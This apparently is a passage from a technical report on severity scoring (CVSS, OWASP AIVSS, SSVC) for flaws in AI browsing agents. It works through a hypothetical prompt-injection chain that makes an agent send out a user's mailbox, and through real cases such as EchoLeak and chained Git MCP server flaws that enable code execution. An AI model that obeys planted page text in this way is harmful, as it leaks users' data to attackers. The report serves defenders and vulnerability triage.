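The score rates severity, which is how bad a successful attack would be and how easy it is to carry out. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and what they would find. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) notes that FIRST emphasises the same point.

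The base score assumes a reasonable worst case. According to the specification for version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), analysts should also assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly. A CVSS analyst would therefore not consider the SOPBench attacker unusual for knowing what data the agent had just handled.

However, analysts should count only harm they are confident the attacker can cause. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* gives the example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The attacker might use the password to take over the server, but the analyst doesn't know whether there is anywhere to use it, so the score counts only the loss of the password. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and could log in again as the administrator,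 the analyst scores a full takeover. So how much of a chain one score covers depends on what the analyst knows about the rest of the system.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3 is still the most widely used, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems. Many vulnerabilities now have a score under both versions.

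Version 4.0 removes the Scope metric, which is its most important change for chains. Analysts instead rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for any subsequent system that the flaw affects. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read files on the computer that hosts it, the host is a subsequent system. But if a flaw in a simple PDF reader exposes other files on the same computer, FIRST counts no subsequent system, because the reader has no security domain of its own.

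Developers can find this distinction hard to apply. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a post on the XWiki software project's forum, the writer struggles with FIRST's statement that cross-site scripting harms the user's browser as a subsequent system. Browsers isolate web applications from one another, so the writer can't see how the browser itself is harmed.

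Version 4.0 also narrows attack complexity to defences that the attacker has to get around, and moves other conditions the attack needs, such as winning a race between two processes, to a new metric called attack requirements. User interaction can now be passive or active. Asking an agent to summarise a page with planted text would probably count as passive, and approving a warning as active.

CVSS version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons rather than a short formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors, counting the optional metrics, into 270 groups. Experts compared the severity of the groups, and their judgements were turned into an order using a method for ranking chess players. Analysts therefore need a calculator program for version 4.0, although they can work out version 3.1 scores by hand.

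### FIRST's guidance on chaining

The CVSS user guide has a section on exploit chains, which it calls vulnerability chaining. Chaining is "not a formal metric", so no value in a vector shows that a score is for a chain. The guide leaves most decisions about how to score a chain to the analyst.

An analyst who scores a chain is responsible for identifying the vulnerabilities in it, and should list each one's score beside the chained score. The analyst may also describe the kinds of flaws that attackers often combine with these, or list related CVEs that are known or very likely to be part of such a chain. FIRST points out that naming only the general kinds of flaws warns users without giving attackers new ideas.

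When one vulnerability can be exploited only after another, the analyst may score them together. The combined vector uses the least restrictive attack conditions and the most serious impact. In FIRST's example, one flaw gives full control of a machine but requires a local account. Another lets a remote attacker run code on the machine if a user interacts, but with little impact. The remote flaw provides the local access the first needs, so the chain is scored with the remote flaw's attack conditions and the local flaw's full impact.

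The rule works well for this example because one of the flaws has a High impact on its own. It works less well when all the flaws are minor.

The guidance also covers only chains that somebody has already identified. A company can't use it to add up all the flaws in a product. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) found no method for doing this in the official documents and proposed an algorithm for it.

### A worked example

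Suppose a browsing agent has three flaws. Text on a page can steer the agent's answers. Under certain unusual conditions, the agent includes a few details from another signed-in site in an answer. Under others, it sends a short piece of the conversation to an outside server. An attacker can use the first flaw to trigger the other two at will, making the agent read the user's mailbox and send out its contents.

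| | Vector (version 3.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steered answer | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | 4.3 Medium |
| Details from another site | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 3.1 Low |
| Conversation sent out | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 3.1 Low |
| The chain | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.4 High |

Version 3.1 gives each answer a number. A Network attack vector counts as 0.85, Low attack complexity as 0.77, High attack complexity as 0.44, no required privileges as 0.85 and required user interaction as 0.62. An impact counts as 0.56 if High, 0.22 if Low and 0 if None. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives three steps for combining these numbers.

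1. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by the first four numbers. For the steered answer and the chain, this is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. High complexity lowers it to 1.62 for the two leaks.
2. Impact starts from 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). With only one kind of harm, this is just that harm's number, so 0.22 for each part and 0.56 for the chain. If the scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the result by 6.42, which gives each part an impact of 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. If the scope has changed, it uses a steeper equation, which gives the chain 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.99.
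3. The base score is the sum of the two, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope has changed. The formula caps it at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

The steered answer therefore scores 2.84 + 1.41 = 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3. Each leak scores 1.62 + 1.41 = 3.03, which rounds up to 3.1. The chain scores 1.08 × (2.84 + 3.99), which rounds up to 7.4.

The chain scores 7.4, while its three flaws score at most 4.3 and average 3.5. The chain scores higher because it exposes a whole mailbox, which is a High confidentiality impact, and crosses a security boundary, which no single flaw does. Replacing the steered answer's Low integrity impact with a High confidentiality impact would raise its score to 6.5, and changing the scope would add the other 0.9 points. Adding the three flaws' scores would not work either, because the total of 10.5 exceeds the CVSS maximum of 10.

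FIRST's combining rule also scores the chain too low, at 5.4. It takes Low complexity and Low integrity from the steered answer, and Low confidentiality from the leaks. Because the rule picks the worst impact among the parts, it can't produce an impact that none of them has. An analyst can still justify 7.4 by scoring the final outcome directly, but only if they are confident that the whole chain works, which usually requires someone to build it first.

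A company that promptly fixes everything rated High and leaves the rest for later would leave all three flaws open.

### Which answers are open to dispute

The choice of attack vector is fairly certain, because FIRST says to choose Network when a browser or its extension contains the flaw and receives the malicious data itself. Reasonable analysts could disagree about several of the other metrics, and a different value for just one often changes the severity band.

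| Changed answer | Possible reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.4 High |
| Scope unchanged | The agent already had permission to read the mailbox | 6.5 Medium |
| Complexity High | The planted text works only sometimes | 6.1 Medium |
| Confidentiality Low | Only a few messages fit through the leak | 4.7 Medium |
| Integrity Low as well | The agent also gives the user a false answer | 8.2 High |
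| No user interaction | The agent checks the page on a schedule | 8.6 High |

Scope is the hardest metric to decide. The mailbox belongs to another company's website with its own login, which suggests a changed scope. But one of the user guide's examples concerns an application that already gives users restricted access to shared resources. If an attacker exploits a flaw in it to reach more of those resources, FIRST counts no impact on a subsequent system, because a valid path across the boundary already existed. A browsing agent with the user's logins also has such a path. On this reading, the permission that makes the theft possible also leaves the scope unchanged, which lowers the chain's version 3.1 score from High to Medium.

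### EchoLeak: one score for a whole chain

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one CVE for the entire chain. Microsoft scored it 9.3, but NVD scored it 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| How the attack works | Network, Low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction | The same |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
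| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Score | 9.3 Critical | 7.5 High |

The two assessors rate the attack as equally easy and differ only on its effects. Changing the scope in NVD's vector raises the score to 8.6, and then adding a Low integrity impact raises it to 9.3.

Neither assessor gave reasons in the record. NVD probably chose no integrity impact because it works from public information, and the one-sentence public description mentions only information disclosure. Microsoft knew much more about the attack and might have counted the altered answer as an integrity impact. On scope, NVD's choice fits the example of the valid path, since Copilot is supposed to read the user's mail. Microsoft's choice is also defensible, because the data left through other parts of its system.

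Microsoft and NVD might both have been wrong to rate the vulnerability as requiring no user interaction. The attacker only has to send the email, but Copilot puts it in the model's context when the user asks a question. If that question counts as interaction, Microsoft's score drops to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5.

Microsoft's vector also includes version 3.1's optional temporal metrics, which lower the score to 8.1 because no exploit was proven and an official fix existed. News reports quoted the worst-case score of 9.3, even though Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

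FIRST's chaining guidance would suggest listing the filter, the link removal and the overly broad list of domains as separate vulnerabilities with their own scores, but the record doesn't do this. A customer learns that the whole attack was severe, but not which parts might recur in another attack.

### The Git server: three scores and none for the chain

Programmers use Git to track changes to their files, and a folder that Git tracks is called a repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to tools. Anthropic's official Git server for MCP lets an assistant use Git on the user's computer. The server isn't part of a browser, but text planted in a web page can affect it if the assistant reads the page.

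The security company Cyata published three flaws in this server on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). GitHub assigned each flaw its own CVE and scored it under CVSS version 4.0. NVD later scored the flaws under version 3.1. The table uses records from GCVE and, for CVE-2025-68144, from the security company Intruder.

| CVE | Flaw | GitHub, version 4.0 | NVD, version 3.1 |
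|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Can create a repository in any folder it can access | 6.5 Medium | 8.8 High |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Can overwrite files | 6.3 Medium | 7.1 High |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Ignores a setting that limits it to one repository | 6.4 Medium | 9.1 Critical |

Press reports are a poor source for these scores. The Hacker News (2026) gives CVE-2025-68145 scores of 7.1 and 6.3, but in the records those scores belong to CVE-2025-68144. NVD's page can also be incomplete at first. An old copy of NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) has only GitHub's score of 6.3, because NVD had not yet made its own assessment.

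GitHub rates all three flaws Medium, while NVD rates none of them Medium. The ratings differ mainly because GitHub and NVD assign the harm to different systems. GitHub recorded all of the impact on subsequent systems, presumably the rest of the user's computer, and none on the Git server. NVD left the scope unchanged, so it counted the harm as harm to the server itself.

Version 4.0 gives much less weight to harm that falls only on subsequent systems. CVE-2025-68143 needs no privileges and has High confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts on subsequent systems, yet it scores only 6.5. In the user guide, the flaw that reveals an administrator's password to someone with a local account scores 8.5, because its High impacts are on the vulnerable system. In version 3.1, by contrast, vulnerabilities with a changed scope often score significantly higher, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems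 Diverge* (2026) notes. A changed scope would have raised NVD's 8.8 to 9.6. Deciding that the harm lies entirely beyond the flawed component therefore raises the score in version 3.1 and lowers it in version 4.0. This matters for browsing agents because most of the damage they can do is to other sites.

NVD was also inconsistent about user interaction. It recorded that the first two flaws need it and that CVE-2025-68145 doesn't, although an attacker can reach all three by planting text for the assistant to read. GitHub rated all three as needing passive interaction. If NVD had recorded that CVE-2025-68145 needs interaction too, it would have scored the flaw 8.1 instead of 9.1.

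These records contain no score for the combination, although it was the most serious finding. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could run programs on the user's computer if the assistant also had a way to write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server. Techzine judged that each of the three flaws alone would have interested attackers much less.

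Applying FIRST's combining rule to the three CVEs gives a score of 9.8 with NVD's vectors and 6.5 with GitHub's. The GitHub result is the same as the score for CVE-2025-68143 alone, because that flaw already has the most severe value of the three for every metric. Neither result includes the Filesystem server, because its ability to write files is an intended function and so has no CVE or vector to combine.

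Cyata's timeline suggests that the flaws were hard to judge before anyone had built the chain. Cyata reported CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68145 to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that don't require a fix. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report with the file-overwriting flaw and a demonstration of code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. NVD eventually scored the two flaws in the first report 8.8 and 9.1.

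Assessors disagree on whether EchoLeak was worse than the two Git flaws, CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68145. NVD gave EchoLeak 7.5, lower than its scores for the Git flaws, while the vendors gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the Git flaws about 6.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which uses a separate scheme, agreed with the vendors' order, rating the technical impact of EchoLeak as "total" and that of the Git flaws as "partial". A difference of a point or two between agent vulnerabilities scored by different people therefore means very little.

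### Attacks that work only sometimes

No CVSS base metric measures how often an exploit succeeds. In the field CVSS comes from, a working exploit usually succeeds every time, but a prompt injection may succeed only some of the time.

FIRST states that attack complexity in CVSS 4.0 is unrelated to how many attempts an attacker needs. The new attack requirements metric is a better fit for an injection that works only some of the time. Its examples include race conditions, where the attacker may have to try several times because success depends on something they can't fully control. A model's response to planted text is similar. But the metric has only two values, so an injection that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts would be rated the same. In version 3.1, rating attack complexity High lowers the score of the chain in the worked example from 7.4 to 6.1, whatever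 the injection's success rate.

Ignoring an attack's success rate is partly justified, since severity isn't meant to include likelihood. But vendors reduce the danger of injections mainly by making them succeed less often. If a vendor trains its model until an attack that worked 50% of the time works 0.1% of the time, its users are much safer, yet the base score may not change.

A related problem is that version 4.0 rates complexity as High whether the attacker has to evade one protection, such as a filter, or five. EchoLeak got past several, and both assessors still rated its complexity Low under version 3.1. That is reasonable if the attacker could write one email that worked against every customer, but it also means that Microsoft's layers of checks had no effect on the score once someone had found a way through them all.

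### Permissions and missing CVEs

A permission that an agent has by design is not a vulnerability, so it gets no CVSS score. It can affect a score only through the impact of another flaw. For example, the same prompt injection might have no confidentiality impact in an agent that only reads public pages, but a High confidentiality impact in an agent with access to the user's mailbox.

FIRST's guidance on software libraries (code that many programs share) offers a way to handle this. An analyst scores the library for a reasonable worst case, then scores each product that uses it based on how it does so. If a product never calls the faulty code, its score is 0. The makers of a browsing agent could score a language model's weakness to injection the same way, once for the model's worst case and again for each agent built on it. But two people with the same agent may have signed in to very different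 accounts, so even a score for one product would hide large differences. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, tries to account more fully for what an agent can do.

Some flaws in a chain can't have a CVE. NVD notes that under the CVE Program's definition, a vulnerability must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The overly broad list of domains exploited in EchoLeak might not have qualified by itself. A flaw like that would have no CVE and no score, so a security team that tracks its work by CVE wouldn't see it.

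Vendors also have less reason to request a CVE for a service that runs on their own servers. The identifier mainly helps customers check whether they have installed a fix, and for a hosted service the vendor installs it for everyone. Such services can still receive CVEs. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, and its record has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". *From Description to Score* (2025) explains that approved organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, some of which are companies, assign and score CVEs. A vendor may therefore decide whether a flaw in its own product gets an identifier.

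A flaw without a CVE has no NVD record, so it gets no second assessment of its severity. Flaws in software on the user's computer can also lack a CVE, as BragJack did in Comet and two other products. Counting CVEs would make those three products look safer than Chrome and Edge.

### The case for environmental metrics

Defenders of CVSS can reply that many of these complaints are about the base score alone, which was not meant to describe any particular organisation's situation. Version 4.0 also has threat metrics, which account for known exploits, and environmental metrics, which let an organisation adjust the score to its own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains how to use them and says that doing so leads to better priorities. FIRST also recommends labels that distinguish a base score (CVSS-B) from one that includes threat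 and environmental metrics (CVSS-BTE).

The reply is partly right. Version 3.1 also has environmental metrics, and they can correct the score in the worked example. Suppose a company knows that its agent can read staff mailboxes and send data out. The company can override the metric values for the steered-answer flaw, setting scope to Changed and confidentiality to High. This raises the score from 4.3 to 8.2, so a policy of fixing High flaws first would include it.

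The company has to make exactly this adjustment, though. Environmental metrics also include a setting for how important confidentiality is, but raising it to protect the mailbox wouldn't change the score. The formula multiplies this importance by the flaw's own confidentiality impact, which is zero for the steered answer. To enter the right values, the company must already know that the flaw can lead to the mailbox, so environmental metrics can record a chain only after someone has found it.

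Threat metrics help even less with a new chain, because in version 4.0 they can only lower the score. They lower it most for an attack that nobody has yet used or published.

Many organisations don't make these adjustments. NVD provides only base scores and leaves the adjustments to the people who use the software. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* cites experts who say most organisations focus on the base score. Synack sells security testing, but the claim is plausible because adjusting thousands of scores takes time. A person using a browsing agent at home has no security team to adjust them.

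FIRST suggests automating the work by linking scan results to a database of the company's equipment, giving the example of 100 servers, each with a record of how sensitive it is and whether it faces the internet. This is practical for servers, which change slowly. For browsing agents, the database would need to list every account each agent can use and every tool it can call, and it would be out of date as soon as an employee signed in to another site.

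## Scoring systems for AI agents and how vendors triage reports

Under CVSS, each company has to work out what its own browsing agents can reach. OWASP is developing an alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which includes an agent's abilities in the score. OWASP presented a draft in November 2025 and expected to release version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, still appeared to be the latest version in early December.

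### How AIVSS raises a CVSS score

An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a program that only produces reports but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

Ten factors determine the increase. The assessor scores each one 0 if the agent lacks it, 0.5 if the agent has it to a limited extent and 1 if the agent has it fully. The last column of the table gives OWASP's scores for one of its examples, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results.

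| Factor | What a full score means | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on important systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools on plain-language instructions | 1 |
| Contextual awareness | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | May act very differently on the same input | 1 |
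| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or run code it has written | 1 |
| Sum | | 6.5 |

Two equations turn the sum into a score:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
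- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because prompt injections are often ordinary sentences, which attackers can easily reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP describes the 0.67 value as provisional.

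The assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. Adding the uplift of 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 gives an AIVSS score of 7.1, which the default mitigation factor of 1 leaves unchanged. Other assumptions about the same flaw give quite different scores.

| Changed assumption | AIVSS score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 High |
| The assistant has broad, powerful tools | 7.8 High |
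| Nobody knows of an exploit | 4.7 Medium |
| Strong safeguards | 4.7 Medium |
| Strong safeguards and no known exploit | 3.1 Low |

All ten factors have equal weight, so powerful tools add only 0.7 points, about as much as long-term memory. But in an exploit chain, one missing tool can matter more than everything else. For example, an agent that can't send data out can't leak a mailbox, even if it has long-term memory. An assessor could partly correct for this by also raising the confidentiality impact in the CVSS score when the agent has tools that can send data out.

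The mitigation factor can also lower the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". One OWASP example, in which an attacker misuses an agent's tools, has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. With strong safeguards, the AIVSS score would be multiplied by 0.67 and fall to 6.6. Safeguards may also be counted twice. In the assistant example, OWASP had already rated attack complexity High because the attacker must avoid triggering safety filters.

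### What the scores can and can't compare

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank severity but don't measure the size of the differences. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may represent much less real harm than the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors to treat all scores within a severity band as equal and not to average scores.

This is sensible advice, but it makes the boundaries between bands very important. A flaw that scores 8.9 is treated the same as one that scores 7.0, but differently from one that scores 9.0. In another OWASP example, an employee plants false information in an agent's database, and the flaw scores 8.9. Two reasonable assessors could easily differ by half a point on a factor, and raising any one factor by that much would bring the score to 9.1 and make the flaw Critical.

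The same caveat applies to the formula's inputs, though OWASP doesn't address this. CVSS scores rank severity, but the formula subtracts them from 10, which treats equal gaps in score as equal gaps in severity. It also assumes a limited ability is exactly half as dangerous as a full one.

The uplift barely changes the order of the flaws in OWASP's ten worked examples, although OWASP expects it to reorder flaws substantially. Ignoring ties, only one pair changes places, and both flaws in that pair are Critical, so OWASP's advice is to treat them as equal. The uplift mainly crowds the scores together at the top. Under CVSS, three of the ten flaws are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. The examples describe serious scenarios without safeguards, so real results might be more spread out. But with the assistant's factor scores and the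 default settings, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get an AIVSS score of 6.3. Scores this close together would give a security team with hundreds of flaws little help in deciding which to fix first.

### One score per flaw

AIVSS scores each flaw separately, even when an attack combines several. OWASP recognises that agents can chain vulnerabilities, and recommends looking for risks that appear only when agents, tools and workflows interact. But the uplift is specific to each vulnerability, and OWASP tells assessors to assess each finding individually. If three minor flaws in an agent together expose a mailbox, AIVSS raises the score of each flaw but doesn't score the combined attack.

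An assessor who already knows the chain can describe it as a single scenario. OWASP does this in its tool misuse example, where planted instructions lead an agent to use its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS part of the score covers the whole sequence, and the uplift adds only 0.5.

OWASP also tells assessors to count harm to every system a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. This guidance could help more with exploit chains than the ten factors do, because the assessor has to consider what happens after the injection. But powerful tools may then raise the score twice, once through the CVSS impact and again as a factor.

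AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to change. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends limiting the agent, for example by restricting its tools or shortening its memory, and says that patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much. That claim is reasonable for prompt injection, but not for an ordinary bug, which a correct patch removes.

### Decision trees

OWASP is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for AI agents, to use alongside AIVSS. SSVC is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA. CISA's ratings of EchoLeak and the Git server flaws are answers to one of the tree's questions.

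In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so? Can an attacker automate the attack? Does the attacker gain total or partial control of the software? How much would the attack harm the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being? The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend (involve managers and fix sooner than usual) or Act (fix as soon as possible).

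A decision tree avoids several of AIVSS's problems. It needs no arithmetic on ordinal values, and an analyst can see which answer led to the decision. It also includes the organisation's circumstances by default, whereas in CVSS they are an optional adjustment that many companies skip.

SSVC handles chains only slightly better, however. Its guidance mentions that one flaw may help an attacker find or reach systems with another, which can affect whether the attack counts as automatable. But an analyst still takes one vulnerability at a time through the tree. The three flaws in the worked CVSS example would each give partial control at most, with no known exploitation, so all three would probably end at Track. Even the complete chain might rate only a little higher until attackers used it, because CISA's tree gives so much weight to active exploitation.

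Organisations can design their own decision trees, so an organisation that uses browsing agents could add a question about chains, such as whether a flaw gives an agent the only capability it lacked from Willison's lethal trifecta. An analyst could answer that without knowing a complete attack, as long as the organisation knows what its agents can already do.

### How vendors answered two research teams

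A vendor has to decide whether a report counts as a vulnerability before anyone scores it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their audit results to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call "thoughtful responses". OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the researchers finished the paper.

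OpenAI thus rejected the audit's strongest demonstration, the data theft on Atlas, while Google responded thoughtfully to weaker evidence about its own browser. The researchers don't report what any vendor changed, so Google's response may not have led to a fix.

The vendors of the browsers that Trail of Bits attacked declined coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor and the researchers agree on when to publish, usually after a fix. Their reasons aren't reported, and declining doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected the findings. Trail of Bits didn't name the products, which made the attacks harder to copy but put little public pressure on any one vendor.

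### Should a report have to include the whole chain?

OpenAI's refusal is easier to understand given that triage staff read many reports that lead to no change. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, similar to the rate for Google's bug reports in general.

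A complete attack saves them much of this work. It proves that the harm is possible and lets engineers test whether their fix stops the attack. It also helps separate bugs from design choices. An agent that reads embedded frames can summarise the whole page, which many users want. If a researcher reports only that the agent can read frames, the vendor may fairly answer that it was built to do so.

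On the other hand, a missing boundary stays open until someone finds the first step in the exploit chain, and that person may be an attacker. When that step is prompt injection, it is also the one vendors have least reason to doubt, since OpenAI itself expects never to solve the problem fully. A researcher who must supply a new injection is therefore proving something the vendor already accepts. The proof is also short-lived, because the next model may resist that particular text even though the agent can still read the other site's frame.

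Anthropic reopened the Git server case only after Cyata had demonstrated code execution, and a less persistent researcher might have given up before then. Researchers who expect vendors to reject reports of single flaws also have less reason to submit them, so a vendor may never learn that two people have each found half of an exploit chain.

For browsing agents, the case against requiring a complete exploit chain seems stronger, as long as the researcher can show that data or actions cross a boundary. Vendors could let researchers simulate the injection, as Iqbal did when he tested INTACT by telling the model to obey planted text. They could pay less for such a report than for a full attack. This would not help with every weak report, but it would separate evidence about the browser from evidence about how well the model resists one particular injected sentence.

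### What the bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw, and its rules influence what researchers look for. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that may not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The program explicitly includes browsing agents, and an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify.

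The 50% rule makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, five independent tries have a 97% chance of at least one success. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 tries for a 95% chance.

But a chain can miss the threshold even when every step meets it, as in the earlier three-step example, which succeeds 36% of the time overall. An attack that works 10% of the time would also miss it, however many users it reached. SOPBench's optimised attack from a recruitment site to Reddit, which worked in 49% of runs, would miss it too.

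OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them. A report about a missing boundary might qualify. The announcement doesn't cover chained reports or how OpenAI would treat a single link in a chain. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules.

Google launched a bounty programme for AI products in October 2025 after acknowledging that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The most serious category requires an attack that changes a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". SecurityWeek reports basic rewards for this category of up to $20,000 in Google's flagship products and $15,000 in its standard ones. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either group.

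Google's examples describe complete attacks. In one from OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In another, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* required less of some kinds of report. They excluded a model's incorrect output if it offered no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path" to harm, which suggests that a researcher could sometimes describe a plausible attack without carrying it out.

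Google treats harmful actions by Chrome's agent as security bugs, but not wrong answers, according to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*. The steered answer in the worked CVSS example, which scored 4.3, might therefore not count as a security bug, although it was the first step in the exploit chain. Google also offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent, as Parker announced. This comes closer to paying a researcher for finding the missing boundary itself, if Google doesn't also require a working injection.

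SecurityWeek also reports that one panel now reviews every submission and pays the highest reward available under either the abuse or the security rules. That should help researchers whose chains combine an injection with an ordinary software bug, since they don't have to choose the right category first.

Microsoft accepted reports of complete attacks for EchoLeak and BragJack, and Anthropic did the same for the Git server and BragJack. These decisions give some idea of how the two vendors treat exploit chains, but they are too few to establish a general policy.

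### The National Vulnerability Database scores fewer flaws

Once a flaw has a CVE, companies have often relied on NVD for an independent severity score, but that score is now less likely to exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to try to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would do this only for selected CVEs.

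NIST made the change because it couldn't keep up with the number of CVEs being submitted. Annual submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but the backlog kept growing. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

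NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists three groups that still get priority:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day;
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses;
- vulnerabilities in critical software, which includes programs with elevated privileges or direct access to networks.

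NIST still lists all other CVEs, but it labels them "Lowest Priority" and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It also moved the backlog of CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can request an analysis by email.

An agentic browser would probably count as critical software. A small extension or a tool that connects an agent to other programs might not, even though either can be an important link in an exploit chain.

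Even for priority CVEs, NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that issued the CVE has already provided one. It may still add one on request, or if an analyst notices the existing score lacks support. Companies will therefore mostly rely on scores from vendors and other issuers, which vary in quality (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026).

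The second score mattered for the Git server because NVD rated all three flaws higher than GitHub did. If GitHub had issued the CVEs after the change, its Medium scores might have been the only ones, and a company that fixes High flaws first would have postponed fixing all three. But vendors don't always give the lower score. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than NVD did.

NIST has also stopped reanalysing a CVE every time someone modifies its record. It now does so only if it knows of a modification that materially affects NIST's own data. If a researcher discovers that an old Low-severity flaw completes a new chain, the old score will stay in place unless someone updates the record and NIST learns that the update matters.

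NIST is looking for ways to catch up, and in August 2026 it asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Automation could provide more scores, but a program that rates each CVE separately would miss exploit chains, as human raters do.

### Patching by score

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the number NIST analysed in all of 2025. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores aren't enough to decide what to patch first. Security teams also need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how exposed the affected systems are and what an attack would cost the business. An expert quoted by Security Magazine goes further, arguing that priorities have always come from "real-world exploitability,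 not database metadata".

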